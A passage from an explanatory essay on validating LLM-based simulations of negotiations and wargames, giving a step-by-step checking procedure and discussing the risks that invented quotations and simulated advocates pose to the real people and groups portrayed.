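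The project doesn't show that the new procedures are safer. The researchers saw only a routine exit, and people may behave very differently when they are afraid. They also rebuilt the simulation after watching the ceremony and then compared it with that same ceremony, which is an easier test than predicting the next one. Staff who trusted the simulation of a routine exit came to trust it for emergencies too, where it may be less accurate.

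### A checking procedure

These steps suit a simulation whose results someone plans to cite. Each can expose a particular error, but none proves that a result is right.

1. State the purpose before the first run, including who will use the result and what finding would change their decision. This stops an exercise in generating ideas from turning into a forecast afterwards. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that adding AI to wargames without a clear purpose can produce "a false sense of precision".

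2. Publish the prompts, the model versions, the scoring rules and every run, including failed ones. Readers can then find hidden instructions and see whether the organisers picked the most convenient transcript. Epstein would add a statement of how the adjudicator worked, how often it disagreed with itself and how many rulings support each conclusion. Secret material may limit publication, in which case a cleared outsider should see the full record.

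3. Vary the wording and layout of each persona while keeping its meaning. This catches results that come from the prompt's format. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changing only the format of a persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by one point, so organisers have to repeat the test for each model.

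4. Swap the models between seats, which catches behaviour that comes from the model rather than the party. Then rerun the adjudicator on the same moves. If the outcome changes, the players' decisions don't explain it.

5. Give one model a single joint prompt about all the parties. In PolicyCast, this predicted effects on the parties better than separate personas did. The comparison exposes role-play that adds length and drama without improving the answer.

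6. Test the simulation against a simple rule on past cases that the model has not seen, and make sure that any search tool excludes later pages. This catches remembered answers, and plausible behaviour that doesn't match what people did.

7. Let the people portrayed, or others who have done their jobs, comment on the transcripts. They can spot missing constraints and positions they would never take, as the university staff did with ramps and families. Their comments also need care, since a campaign group has reason to hide what it would settle for.

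The water negotiation would need 360 runs to cover three wordings and all six ways of assigning three models to three seats, with 20 runs of each combination. At a minute each, the runs would take six hours of computing. Reading the transcripts would take far longer, so reviewers could read a random sample and every run that supports a headline claim.

### The people and groups portrayed

The most obvious risk to a real person is an invented quotation. Suppose a model playing a finance minister writes, "We would default before we accepted these terms." In the transcript, a label above the line shows that a model wrote it. But if someone copies only the sentence into an email, markets or other governments could react to something the minister never said.

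Whole documents can also be mistaken for real ones if the simulation is good. Organisers can put "simulated" in the title, on every page and within the text, so that the label remains when someone copies an extract. They can leave out logos and signatures, and attribute each line to "a model playing the minister" rather than to the minister. If the exercise concerns an office rather than its holder, using an invented name removes most of the risk.

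Errors in these simulations can harm a small campaign group more than a president. A president can correct a false quotation within the hour, but a small group may never learn that officials have read one attributed to it. The model is also more likely to stereotype the group.

Simulated advocates could also replace consultation. An official short of time might ask eleven personas for comments, record that "civil society" was satisfied and never call the groups. The groups would lose the chance to raise facts that aren't in any training text, to change their minds after seeing a draft, and to refuse. Even a correct guess about their views wouldn't give them the influence over a decision that consultation offers. An accurate simulation could even hurt them by showing the government how little they would settle for.

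Officials can use simulated advocates to prepare for a consultation, for example by finding unclear clauses before real groups spend time on them. They should not count the simulated replies as consultation responses, and they should tell the groups if a simulation shaped the draft.

Model providers' rules mainly address deception. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 banned impersonating a person without explicit disclosure in order to deceive. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned impersonation and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A clearly labelled exercise seems compatible with both policies, but releasing a simulated statement as a real one would break them. Both companies may have changed their rules since, so organisers should read the current versions before they start. People who run an open-weight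 model on their own computers may face no such terms, but an invented quotation attributed to a minister would do just as much damage.
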